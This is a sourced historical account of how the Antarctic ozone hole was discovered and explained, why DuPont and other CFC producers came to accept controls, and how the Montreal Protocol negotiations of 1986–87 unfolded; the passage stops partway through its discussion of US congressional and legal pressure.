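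The resolution asked UNEP to reconvene the negotiators and authorised a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". It called for short-term and long-term strategies to control CFC production, emissions and use, wording that left room for both the Toronto plan and the European cap. Countries were to sponsor a workshop on future CFC use and the costs and effects of different controls. The resolution urged governments to limit their own emissions as far as practicable until a protocol took effect. It also instructed the negotiators to take account of the international assessment that Watson was organising.

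## The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole

On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference closed, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements in *Nature* showing that much of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*). The work had begun as an attempt to reassure the public.

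### Measurements at Halley Bay

The survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the mid-1950s from the ground, with a Dobson spectrophotometer (Benedick wrongly describes the readings as balloon measurements). The instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly than the other. The difference gives the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. One hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

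Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and inherited a large backlog of readings on sheets of paper. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* recounts that he wanted to show visitors at an open day that neither Concorde nor spray cans had harmed the ozone layer. He compared that year's ozone readings with those from a decade earlier, expecting them to match, but they did not. As he worked through the backlog, he saw that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s.

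Shanklin's long-term plot of the lowest spring values convinced his head of department, Joseph Farman, that the decline was real. According to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, Farman decided to publish after even larger losses in 1983 and 1984. By then a second British station, about a thousand miles away, had also recorded a decline.

The decline appeared only in spring, and the usual figure of a 40 per cent loss depends on which years one compares. *Good press, bad press* (Howland, 2006) gives a level of about 325 Dobson units for 1957, and the October average at Halley Bay first fell below 200 in 1983, a drop of roughly 40 per cent. Averaging several years gives a smaller loss. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) puts ozone levels in the Octobers of 1980 to 1984 about 30 per cent below those of earlier Octobers.

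Farman and colleagues plotted the October ozone averages on the same graph as concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the Southern Hemisphere, inverting the CFC scale so that the curves ran together. The match was striking, but it could not prove that CFCs were responsible, because many other things had also risen over those decades. The survey's weather records provided a better argument. They showed no obvious change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere, so the team looked for a chemical cause and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine.

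### Why the models missed it

Many of the forecasts governments had been reading came from models of a single column of air at 30° north, roughly the latitude of Cairo. Farman and colleagues complained that people often accepted the results "by default as global estimates". Such models could not represent the air over Antarctica, which spends months in darkness, cut off from the air around it.

The models also covered only reactions between gases, leaving out those on the surfaces of solid or liquid particles. At 12 to 20 kilometres, where most of the Antarctic loss occurs, gas reactions leave almost all the chlorine in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. Reactions on particles can release that chlorine. Sherwood Rowland later said that he and his colleagues had worried about such reactions before they knew of the hole. Solomon (1999) wrote in a review that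 the discovery of the hole "radically altered" the gas-only picture.

The models did not predict how abruptly the loss would begin. Benedick notes that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion before ozone responded, at about 2 parts per billion. In October 1984, Watson gave negotiators a threshold for sudden ozone loss that was at least seven times higher, although the collapse had begun several years earlier.

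### The satellite readings

The ozone hole was discovered with an instrument on the ground, even though NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had measured ozone around the world since 1978. According to Benedick, the satellite data did not reveal the losses because programmers had set the satellite computers to reject any reading far below what the models predicted, so that scientists would not have too much data to handle.

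In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt says he had often told much the same story. He checked it against the recollections of NASA staff and concluded that it was "mostly true, but not quite". The software did flag every value below 180 Dobson units, but it kept the flagged readings. Nobody had seen a reading below 200 before 1983, and the team had not calibrated the instrument for such low values.

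In August 1984 NASA's ozone team began processing the data for October 1983 and noticed a large increase in flagged values. They suspected a faulty sensor and compared the readings with the only Antarctic ground data then publicly available in real time, which came from the South Pole. These showed about 300 units, close to normal. The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had read the wrong channels on their instrument, a mistake they did not report until 1986. The NASA team nevertheless decided that the satellite readings were right. In December 1984 they submitted an abstract on the low values to a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper came out between the submission and the conference.

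Schmidt is right on the main point, because NASA wrote the abstract five months before the *Nature* paper appeared. Benedick is right that a filter existed and that NASA had raised no public alarm. Farman was harsher than either, recalling in an interview for the British Library that the system had flagged something like 70 per cent of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". His account fits the ten months before processing began, but not the months afterwards.

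Poor communication delayed the discovery at least as much as the software did. In a comment on Schmidt's article, Shanklin recalled writing to ask NASA whether the satellite confirmed his low values, and added, "Fortunately there was no reply." The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi measured very low ozone at Syowa station in 1982 and showed the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. Another commenter, Martin Heimann, says that people there told Chubachi to check his calibration.

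### Sun, wind or chlorine

By the summer of 1986 scientists had proposed three causes for the ozone hole: solar activity, a change in air circulation, and chlorine. That August the US National Science Foundation sent an expedition to McMurdo, its main Antarctic base, to test these explanations. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at NOAA, led it. *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Zurer, 1987) describes what the teams found and how they argued about it.

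The solar theory held that energetic particles from the sun produce nitrogen oxides at the top of the atmosphere, and that these sink during the polar night and destroy ozone for three or four years. Solar activity had peaked in 1979, so the timing seemed plausible. If the theory were right, nitrogen oxides would have been abundant over Antarctica and the ozone loss greatest near the top of the stratosphere. Solomon's group found less nitrogen dioxide than they had seen anywhere else in the world, and balloon measurements showed the loss at 12 to 20 kilometres, far lower than the theory predicted. Almost everyone then dropped the solar theory as an explanation for the hole.

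The circulation theory was harder to dismiss. Its supporters thought that winds were moving ozone and nothing was destroying it. They argued that atmospheric waves had weakened since 1979 and were bringing less heat and ozone to the far south, while the spring sun made ozone-poor air rise from below. They pointed out that the places with the largest ozone losses had also cooled the most, and that ozone had declined as far north as 45° south, well beyond the region where polar clouds form. But the link with temperature was ambiguous, because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so a loss of ozone would itself cause cooling.

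Under the circulation theory, rising air should have carried fine particles upwards, but instruments on the Wyoming team's balloons found the particles sinking. David Hofmann, who led the team, joked that the theory now needed "immaculate transport", in which only ozone moved. Jerry Mahlman, a NOAA scientist who thought the theory was still viable, replied that particles tend to sink through the air anyway and so make poor tracers. Nitrous oxide, a gas that comes from the ground, was a better tracer. A group from Stony Brook, New York, first reported surprisingly little of it in the hole, which would have been evidence against rising air, but later revised the figure upwards. The 1986 data weakened the circulation theory but did not rule it out.

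The chlorine theory had to explain how chlorine escaped from its inactive compounds. In 1986 Solomon and colleagues proposed that this happens on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds. In winter the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica, and temperatures can fall below −90°C. Clouds then form even though the stratosphere is extremely dry. Two reactions that hardly occur between gases run quickly on the cloud particles:

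HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

H₂O + ClONO₂ → HOCl + HNO₃

The reactions turn the inactive compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), into chlorine gas (Cl₂) and hypochlorous acid (HOCl). Sunlight easily breaks both apart, releasing active chlorine. The reactions also produce nitric acid (HNO₃), which stays in the cloud particles. This leaves fewer nitrogen compounds in the air to turn the active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.

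For the destruction that follows in spring, Mario Molina, by then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his co-workers proposed a cycle that needs sunlight but no free oxygen atoms:

ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

M is any other molecule that takes part in a collision without changing. The cycle turns two molecules of ozone into three of ordinary oxygen, and both chlorine atoms can then react again. By 1988 scientists attributed about 80 per cent of the Antarctic loss to this cycle.

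The results from McMurdo fitted the chlorine theory well. The Stony Brook group estimated chlorine monoxide at 0.5 to 2 parts per billion, around a hundred times the usual amount at the same height over North America. Solomon's group detected chlorine dioxide, which forms when chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide and had never been found in the atmosphere before. But critics distrusted the Stony Brook figure because it required complicated processing of a blurred signal and the group had just corrected its nitrous oxide results. All the measurements had also been taken from the ground at a single site. At a NASA meeting in June 1987, supporters of the rival theories shouted at each other.

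### Into the hole

To settle the argument, NASA flew instruments into the hole. It based two aircraft at Punta Arenas in southern Chile in August 1987. The ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, carried 14 instruments at about 20 kilometres, where balloons had found the worst loss. A converted DC-8 airliner carried seven more at 12 kilometres and measured the air above the plane. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the industry under suspicion, paid part of the cost.

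The work was dangerous as well as expensive. In *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (Tuck 2017), project scientist Adrian Tuck recalls that the pilot of the first ER-2 flight had doubted the forecast of −90°C, but encountered that temperature at 67° south and had to turn back before his fuel began to freeze. The two aircraft made 25 flights in all.

James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard had built the ER-2's instrument for measuring chlorine monoxide, and two other instruments on the aircraft measured ozone. NOAA's *Research Overview* shows that on 23 August chlorine monoxide rose sharply south of 65° south, but ozone stayed almost level. On 16 September the aircraft flew from Punta Arenas to 72° south. As it entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone fell sharply, according to Zurer (1988), in *Studies on Ozone Destruction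 Expand Beyond Antarctic*.

The two flights together were much stronger evidence than either alone. In August, chlorine monoxide was already present but the ozone was still largely intact. After three weeks of returning sunlight, ozone had fallen in just the region where chlorine monoxide was high. A change in the winds could hardly have produced that sequence within the same boundary. The highest chlorine monoxide reading, 1.3 parts per billion, meant that more than 40 per cent of the roughly 3 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere was in a form that destroys ozone.

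The 1987 hole was the worst up to that time. More than half of the ozone overhead disappeared, including nearly all of it at some heights, and the hole lasted until the end of November. Some caution about the cause remained that month, when Zurer (1987) reported in *Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the early data linked CFCs to the loss but suggested that circulation and chemistry were both involved. Circulation did play a role, because the vortex isolates the air and lets it become cold enough for clouds to form. By May 1988, when the researchers met at Snowmass, Colorado, those who had blamed natural changes in circulation had accepted that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Zurer wrote that, in hindsight, the 1986 expedition had already collected all the key data.

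### What was known when governments signed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley Bay measurements |
| August 1986 | The first expedition goes to McMurdo; NASA scientists publish satellite data confirming the decline |
| Late 1986 | Formal negotiations on a protocol begin |
| 17 August 1987 | The ER-2 makes its first flight towards the hole |
| 16 September 1987 | The ER-2 records the sharp rise in chlorine monoxide; governments sign the Montreal Protocol on the same day |
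| About 30 September 1987 | Scientists announce preliminary results |
| May 1988 | Scientists present their detailed findings at Snowmass |

The negotiators knew about the hole throughout the formal talks, but they signed before anyone had announced proof of its cause. According to Benedick, most scientists during the negotiations regarded the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Watson had promised a statement only for the end of September. Tuck, however, recalls that the aircraft campaign's results had an "immediate impact" on the Montreal meeting. News of the early flights could have reached delegates informally, but the most persuasive measurements could not have influenced the text because the aircraft collected them on the day of the signing.

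### How much the public noticed

Accounts differ on who first called the thinning a "hole". Gavin Schmidt credits Rowland with coining the term in 1985 and *The New York Times* with its first public use that November. Farman thought it came from reporters' conversations with NASA staff about the satellite maps, and that nobody had quite admitted coining it.

Newspapers did not all adopt the word "hole" at once. Columbia University's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism* lists the *Times* article of 7 November 1985 under the headline "Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica". Eight months later, *The Guardian* ran an article headlined "The hole in the heavens".

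NASA's maps showed people what "ozone hole" meant. NASA averaged the satellite readings for each October and coloured them by the amount of ozone, with the South Pole at the centre. Between 1979 and 1985 the centre changed from blue through pink to deep purple. The affected area covered about 20 million square kilometres, more than twice the size of the United States. Anyone could see the patch darken, including the many people who could not have followed an argument about chlorine nitrate. Shanklin told UKRI that politicians could be shown a picture, and that the link with skin cancer made ozone a matter of public health.

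The discovery may not have caused a surge in news coverage. Howland analysed 308 articles on ozone published between 1980 and 2004 by the Associated Press, United Press International and *The New York Times*. The number of arguments in them peaked in 1987, 1990, 1992, 1995 and 2003, mostly years of major treaty meetings, and not in 1985 or 1986. On this evidence, American reporters paid more attention to the diplomacy than to the discovery. However, the counts only measure arguments in a sample of articles, and in 1987 the treaty and the aircraft campaign were both in the news. Scientists were also much more prominent than campaigners in these articles. Over the whole period, Howland linked 45 per cent of the attributed arguments to scientists and 6 per cent to environmental groups.

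Opinion polls suggest that concern about ozone depletion grew, but they do not show exactly when. When pollsters asked Americans in 1983, 1984 and 1985 to name environmental problems that worried them, ozone depletion did not appear among the answers. In May 1989 Gallup read out a list of problems, and 51 per cent said they worried "a great deal" about damage to the ozone layer. People name fewer problems unprompted than they recognise on a list, so the two results are not directly comparable. The Gallup poll also came twenty months after the treaty and more than a year after the NASA-led panel reported losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

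The hole competed with other environmental news for attention, but may also have benefited from it. Mazur and Lee (1993) found that several environmental problems became major American stories at about the same time in the late 1980s, and that each drew attention to the others. Some of the concern about ozone in 1989 may therefore have come from wider alarm about the environment. Even then, fewer of Gallup's respondents worried a great deal about ozone than about more familiar dangers such as air pollution (63 per cent) and polluted rivers and lakes (72 per cent).

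## Why chemical companies came to accept controls

When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, the big chemical producers still held that further limits should wait for better science. Eighteen months later the largest of them accepted an international limit on CFCs.

DuPont's position had been inconsistent from the start. In June 1975 it promised to stop making any compound that reputable evidence showed to be harmful. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted its chairman, Irving Shapiro, calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". The quotation appears in *Du Pont*, a paper by Greenpeace, which campaigned against the company. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes Shapiro as more conciliatory. A lawyer who became chairman in 1974, he thought that open resistance to environmental laws backfired, and he had a senior colleague help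 Congress draft the Toxic Substances Control Act. DuPont supported such general laws while fighting specific rules on its own products.

The 1975 promise also left DuPont to judge which evidence was reputable. In 1979, when the National Academy of Sciences issued its highest forecast of ozone loss, the company said that nobody had detected any loss and that every figure rested on uncertain projections. When EPA proposed in 1980 to extend controls beyond spray cans, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to stop the proposal. Public interest had already faded, the Reagan administration was reluctant to add regulations, and EPA did not adopt the proposal.

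DuPont had meanwhile spent about $70 million looking for CFC replacements in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. By 1980 it had found several compounds that were safer for the ozone layer and physically suited to some uses of CFCs. But manufacturers expected these compounds to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and stopped work on them around 1981. Richard Heckert, a later DuPont chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

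### What the industry accepted in September 1986

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the science, using models and assumptions close to those of the new international assessment. CFC production was growing again, and they found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every case they tested. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

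DuPont let the Alliance announce a change of position first. In September the Alliance endorsed a negotiated worldwide limit on the growth rate of production capacity for the most durable CFCs, though it still saw no actual risk from current use. On paper, the proposed limit was looser than the European Community's cap, which had barred any new capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 since 1980.

DuPont followed with a statement on 26 September. The company concluded that it would be "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions while research continued, and it supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention. It named no ceiling or date. It encouraged companies to release less by improving conservation and recovery of CFCs, but it did not ask governments to cut or end production. Its stated reason was that all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their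 current level, and that nobody could yet say what rate of growth was safe. The statement does not mention the ozone hole, although the newsletter writer Montague reported in December that a company spokesman had cited it as one of the reasons.

The company kept to this narrow position for the next year. When governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use, a DuPont spokeswoman said there was no need for cutbacks because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment" (Los Angeles Times, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to change to new chemicals, while EPA wanted ten. DuPont supported the treaty anyway because it preferred a compromise among many governments to a stricter American law.

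DuPont had still conceded more than it intended. It said in its statement that industry could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years if it had the right incentives. EPA and environmental groups could now cite the largest producer when arguing for a complete phase-out.

### Whether substitutes were ready

Chemists knew where to look for replacements. A molecule of CFC-12 contains two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which mostly breaks down in the lower atmosphere, so less of its chlorine reaches the stratosphere. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine. Companies had been patenting HCFCs and HFCs since the 1930s, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023).

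But before a known chemical can become a product, someone has to find a way to make it cheaply in bulk, test whether it is toxic, and redesign the equipment that will use it. In 1987, this work was much further along for some uses than for others.

| Use of CFCs | Leading replacement | State in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Hydrocarbons and mechanical pumps | On sale, often cheaper than CFCs |
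| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 | In large-scale production; American regulators approved it for fast-food foam in 1988 |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a | Known and patented, but not in large-scale production or fully tested |
| Cleaning electronics | None that the industry accepted | Producers expected CFC-113 to be the hardest to replace |

HFC-134a was the most important substitute because it behaved much like CFC-12 and contained no chlorine. In September 1987 DuPont's spokeswoman said the company was five to seven years from producing alternatives, and in 1988 the trade press expected no commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. In March 1988 refrigerator makers were "pinning" their hopes on DuPont, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Carmakers wanted a phase-out slow enough for alternatives to appear.

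Progress then came faster than expected. DuPont had revived its research programme in 1986, before the treaty, and Falkner reports that it committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. (The spokeswoman's total of only $15 million up to September 1987 is hard to reconcile with Falkner's $70 million for the 1970s, unless she was counting only the revived programme.) In 1989 DuPont announced that it would start producing HFC-134a commercially by the end of 1990.

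Before the treaty, American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives in spray cans. For refrigerators, car air conditioners and electronics, the industry had promising candidates and a rough idea of what they would cost, but nothing it could sell in quantity. Some later writers have nevertheless described the substitutes as already available. Dugoua cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty.

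### Why DuPont moved before its rivals

DuPont always said that it had followed the science. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC division, repeated the claim in 1988 (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*). The 1986 review partly supports him, because it explains why the company asked for a limit on growth in particular. But DuPont had fought controls in 1979 and 1980, when the academy's forecasts were several times higher than those of the mid-1980s. By 1986, the trend in production and the politics had changed.

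Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, and environmentalists had sued the agency to make it regulate.

American producers had already seen how a national ban could hurt them. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that they lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling propellant. The ban also left American factories with spare capacity, which held CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. A treaty would bind European producers as well. DuPont's statement gave "trade and economic equity issues" as one reason for acting internationally, and the company's support for the protocol depended on assurances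 that the terms would not give European producers an advantage.

Maxwell and Briscoe also argue that DuPont hoped to make money from substitutes. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become cheap bulk chemicals with poor margins. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. Buyers would probably accept the price, since refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But nobody would pay it while CFCs remained cheap and plentiful, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes.

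The commercial logic is sound, but the evidence that it drove the decision is weaker. DuPont asked for 20 to 30 years to make the transition and insisted in September 1987 that no cuts were needed, which a company eager to open a new market is unlikely to do. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue that year. Some observers have suggested that expiring patents gave DuPont a reason to abandon the old products, but company officials denied this. Falkner regards the treaty as a second-best outcome for the producers, who had resisted regulation for over a decade and then had to pay for the conversion. The threat of American rules best explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986 and wanted a treaty, while the prospect of selling substitutes made the change less costly.

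ICI and Atochem had a larger market to protect and less to fear at home, because their governments had not banned CFC sprays and were not threatening to. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted to use the treaty against them. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one high enough to allow some growth. They also had unusual access to the negotiations. Benedick recalls that company executives often served on official delegations, and that the Americans once came across a European Community negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks.

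After governments signed the Protocol, a new division opened between the companies over which substitutes to produce. ICI concentrated on HFCs and built no new capacity for HCFCs, while DuPont and Atochem invested in both. Governments' negotiating positions followed these investments. By the early 1990s, most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, while the United States and France, home to the two largest producers, were defending them.

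### Joint testing and the firms that stopped using CFCs

No company could sell a new refrigerant until it knew whether the chemical was poisonous, and long-term animal studies take years. In late 1987 and early 1988 the producers set up two joint programmes to share the work, one on toxicity and one on what the substitutes would do in the environment. Thirteen companies from around the world took part at first, rising to seventeen by the mid-1990s. Derelanko's *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives*, which gives the view of a toxicologist at Allied-Signal, a member company, presents the toxicity programme as a way to get safety data sooner.

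The testers began with HFC-134a and HCFC-123 and later added six other compounds. They had almost finished by late 1995, according to a summary of the results, *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety of selected fluorocarbon alternatives*. The companies shared the tests but still raced each other to build factories.

The quickest replacement happened with little help from the chemical producers. Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and had long argued that they needed it. The American military, the largest buyer of electronics, required suppliers to clean with CFCs. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a smaller firm, Petroferm, announced that a solvent derived from a natural product could clean the boards instead. Other companies, including the Canadian equipment maker Nortel, looked for similar methods, and some manufacturers changed their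 processes so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

Falkner suggests that this industry moved so fast because cleaning was a tiny part of the finished product's value, the companies had no close ties to their chemical suppliers, and they were used to changing how they made things. Refrigerator makers, by contrast, worked closely with the chemical producers and mostly waited for them. Use of ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

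### Whether rules forced the technology

Falkner thinks companies had an influence on the Montreal Protocol that many accounts leave out. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was feasible. He calls the resulting influence "technological power", the power to direct innovation and decide when it reaches the market. The accounts he criticises describe the protocol as "technology-forcing", meaning that governments set a limit and companies had to invent ways to meet it.

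His best evidence is that outcomes varied under the same treaty, which the treaty alone cannot explain. European spray-can makers rejected the HCFC-22 that the producers offered them and switched to hydrocarbons, which made it easier for their governments to consider tougher limits in 1990. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt manufacturer in 1992 to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 such models had 90 per cent of the German household market. American manufacturers stayed with HFC-134a, helped by safety rules that kept hydrocarbons out.

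Dugoua also tested whether the treaty increased research. She chose 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts had identified as likely substitutes, and counted how often they appeared in American patents and in scientific articles. She compared them with 28 hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals with no connection to ozone, whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. If a general boom in chemical research had caused any increase, both groups should have shown it.

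From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison. The average before the treaty was 5.4 a year, so this was an increase of almost 400 per cent. Articles rose by more than 500 per cent. Because many patents mention several of the substitutes, Dugoua also treated all 14 as a single unit and compared them with a weighted combination of pollutants chosen to match their earlier record. The increases were smaller but still large, at about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles.

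If companies had kept finished substitutes secret, they would have had good reason to patent them before their rivals did once the treaty was signed. Dugoua found no spike in patents in the months after September 1987, only a gradual rise that became statistically significant in 1989. DuPont and Allied applied within weeks for a few patents that others later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some techniques. Consumer pressure does not seem to explain the rise, because patents also increased for substitutes used only in industrial processes that shoppers never see.

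The study cannot separate the effect of the 1987 text from the effects of events soon after it. Dugoua says her estimates include the effect of the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992 and of the national laws that carried them out. They would also include any effect of DuPont's decision in March 1988 to leave the CFC business, which showed its customers that supplies would end. Patents lag behind research, so part of the rise in 1989 may have come from work that companies began in 1986, when they expected limits but did not yet face them.

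Even so, there is strong evidence that regulation, or the expectation of it, started the research. DuPont dropped its programme when the threat of rules receded around 1981 and revived it when the threat returned. Falkner is more persuasive about what happened next, when the companies' choices affected which chemicals replaced CFCs and how quickly governments thought they could tighten the limits. Dugoua's own explanation allows for this, because it holds that a modest first limit led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next one. In 1987 neither producers nor users accepted that a complete phase-out was feasible. By 1989 the treaty's technology panel, which included industry experts, judged that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000.

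## The negotiations of 1986 and 1987 and the dispute inside the Reagan administration

Governments had not negotiated over ozone for eighteen months when American producers accepted a limit on CFCs in September 1986. In the meantime, UNEP had held the workshops that the Vienna resolution called for. Officials and economists met in Rome in May 1986 to discuss future CFC use, and in Leesburg, Virginia, in September to discuss ways of controlling it. Formal talks opened in Geneva on 1 December.

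The State Department settled the American position only three days before the talks. It told the delegation to seek an early freeze on emissions, then scheduled cuts of up to 95 per cent that would spare only uses without a commercial substitute. Governments would review the science regularly and could change the schedule. In an attachment to *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), the department reasoned that nobody could name a safe level of emissions, so the treaty should give companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. It also saw a diplomatic advantage in cutting emissions nearly to zero. Developing countries could demand a fair share of the emissions permitted under a permanent ceiling, but they would have less interest in a share of products that were becoming obsolete.

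The European Community wanted a ceiling, in line with the capacity cap that already applied to its own producers. It also wanted the treaty to cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12, as did Japan and the Soviet Union.

### From a 95 per cent phase-down to a freeze and two cuts

At the December session, delegates agreed that emissions needed international control but disagreed about which chemicals to include, how far and how fast to cut, and how to divide the limits between countries. According to the State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), some proposals would have allocated emissions by population and national income, which the Americans thought would put them at a serious disadvantage. The sides moved closer at the second session, in Vienna in February 1987, and in the discussions after it. By late April the Community and Japan had accepted the principle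 of a freeze followed by cuts. The Community first offered a 20 per cent cut within six years of the treaty's entry into force.

In early April UNEP had brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare what their models predicted under the same control plans. A cabinet paper of May 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), noted that all the models gave similar ozone losses for the same CFC emissions, "within acceptable limits". The models also shared faults, such as underestimating ozone above 35 kilometres, where instruments found as much as 30 to 50 per cent more than the models did. Because the models agreed, a delegate who disliked one forecast could no longer easily find a milder one from another model, although the shared faults meant that this agreement did not prove the forecasts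 right.

The model comparison can explain only part of the European shift, because the Community had begun to change its position at or soon after the February session. It improved its offer after the modellers met, and by early May it had formally proposed making the 20 per cent cut after four years instead of six and had accepted that the treaty should also cover CFC-113.

Tolba, the head of UNEP, took part in person for the first time at the third session, in Geneva from 27 to 30 April. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, describes how he gathered a few heads of delegation in a small group, including those of the United States, Britain, the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union. John Negroponte was the assistant secretary of state responsible for the talks. The group produced a draft known as the Chairman's Text, which contained three steps:

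- a freeze at 1986 levels within two years of entry into force;
- a 20 per cent cut after four years;
- a further 30 per cent cut, either after six years if a majority of the parties voted for it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted against it.

For the last step, the Community and Japan preferred to require a vote in favour, so the cut would not happen if governments could not agree. Canada, the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand preferred an automatic cut, which would go ahead even if governments were deadlocked.

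No delegation formally accepted the draft. Canada and the Nordic countries suggested that it might be too weak, while the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union suggested that it might be too strong. Some American environmentalists were disappointed that their delegation had not held out for 95 per cent.

### How delegates treated the ozone hole

Scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the hole over Antarctica, and the American government left it out of the case for controls. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, explained why in draft testimony to the Senate in May 1987, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The agency's risk assessment and the decisions made so far assumed that nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused the hole or whether it had implications for the rest of the world. Thomas added that early evidence from the first Antarctic expedition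 suggested that chlorine played a part. Neither the paper on which Reagan recorded his decisions in June nor his instructions to the delegation mentions Antarctica.

This caution protected the negotiators because NASA's aircraft were due to fly into the hole in August and September. If the flights had shown a natural cause, a case built on the hole would have failed just as ministers were arriving in Montreal. Benedick recalls insisting that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents could not use an overstatement against them.

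The hole may still have influenced governments. Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated the article on control measures for the United States, remembers it as one of the big events affecting the talks. In an interview published by ADST, which collects oral histories of American diplomats, he says the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially worried because ozone loss was greatest near the poles and fair-skinned people faced the highest risk of skin cancer. But Finland, Norway and Sweden had pressed for limits before anyone reported the hole, so the hole can at most have strengthened their position.

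### The lawsuit, Congress and the campaign abroad

The United States might have had to regulate CFCs even without a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had petitioned for the spray-can ban in 1974, had sued EPA for failing to regulate further. Under a court-approved settlement, the agency had to publish a proposed decision on new controls by 1 May 1987 and a final decision by 1 November. The deadline for the proposed decision later moved to 1 December. Because the Clean Air Act allowed EPA to act without proof of harm, the agency would have found it hard to justify doing nothing.

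Congress was also pressing for cuts. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 per cent and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Bills in both houses would have imposed cuts of up to 95 per cent on the United States alone.

These threats let the treaty's supporters in the administration use the argument that had already persuaded DuPont, that a treaty was better than controls on American companies alone. But Thomas warned a House subcommittee in March that other countries might feel less pressure to agree if the United States acted alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*.

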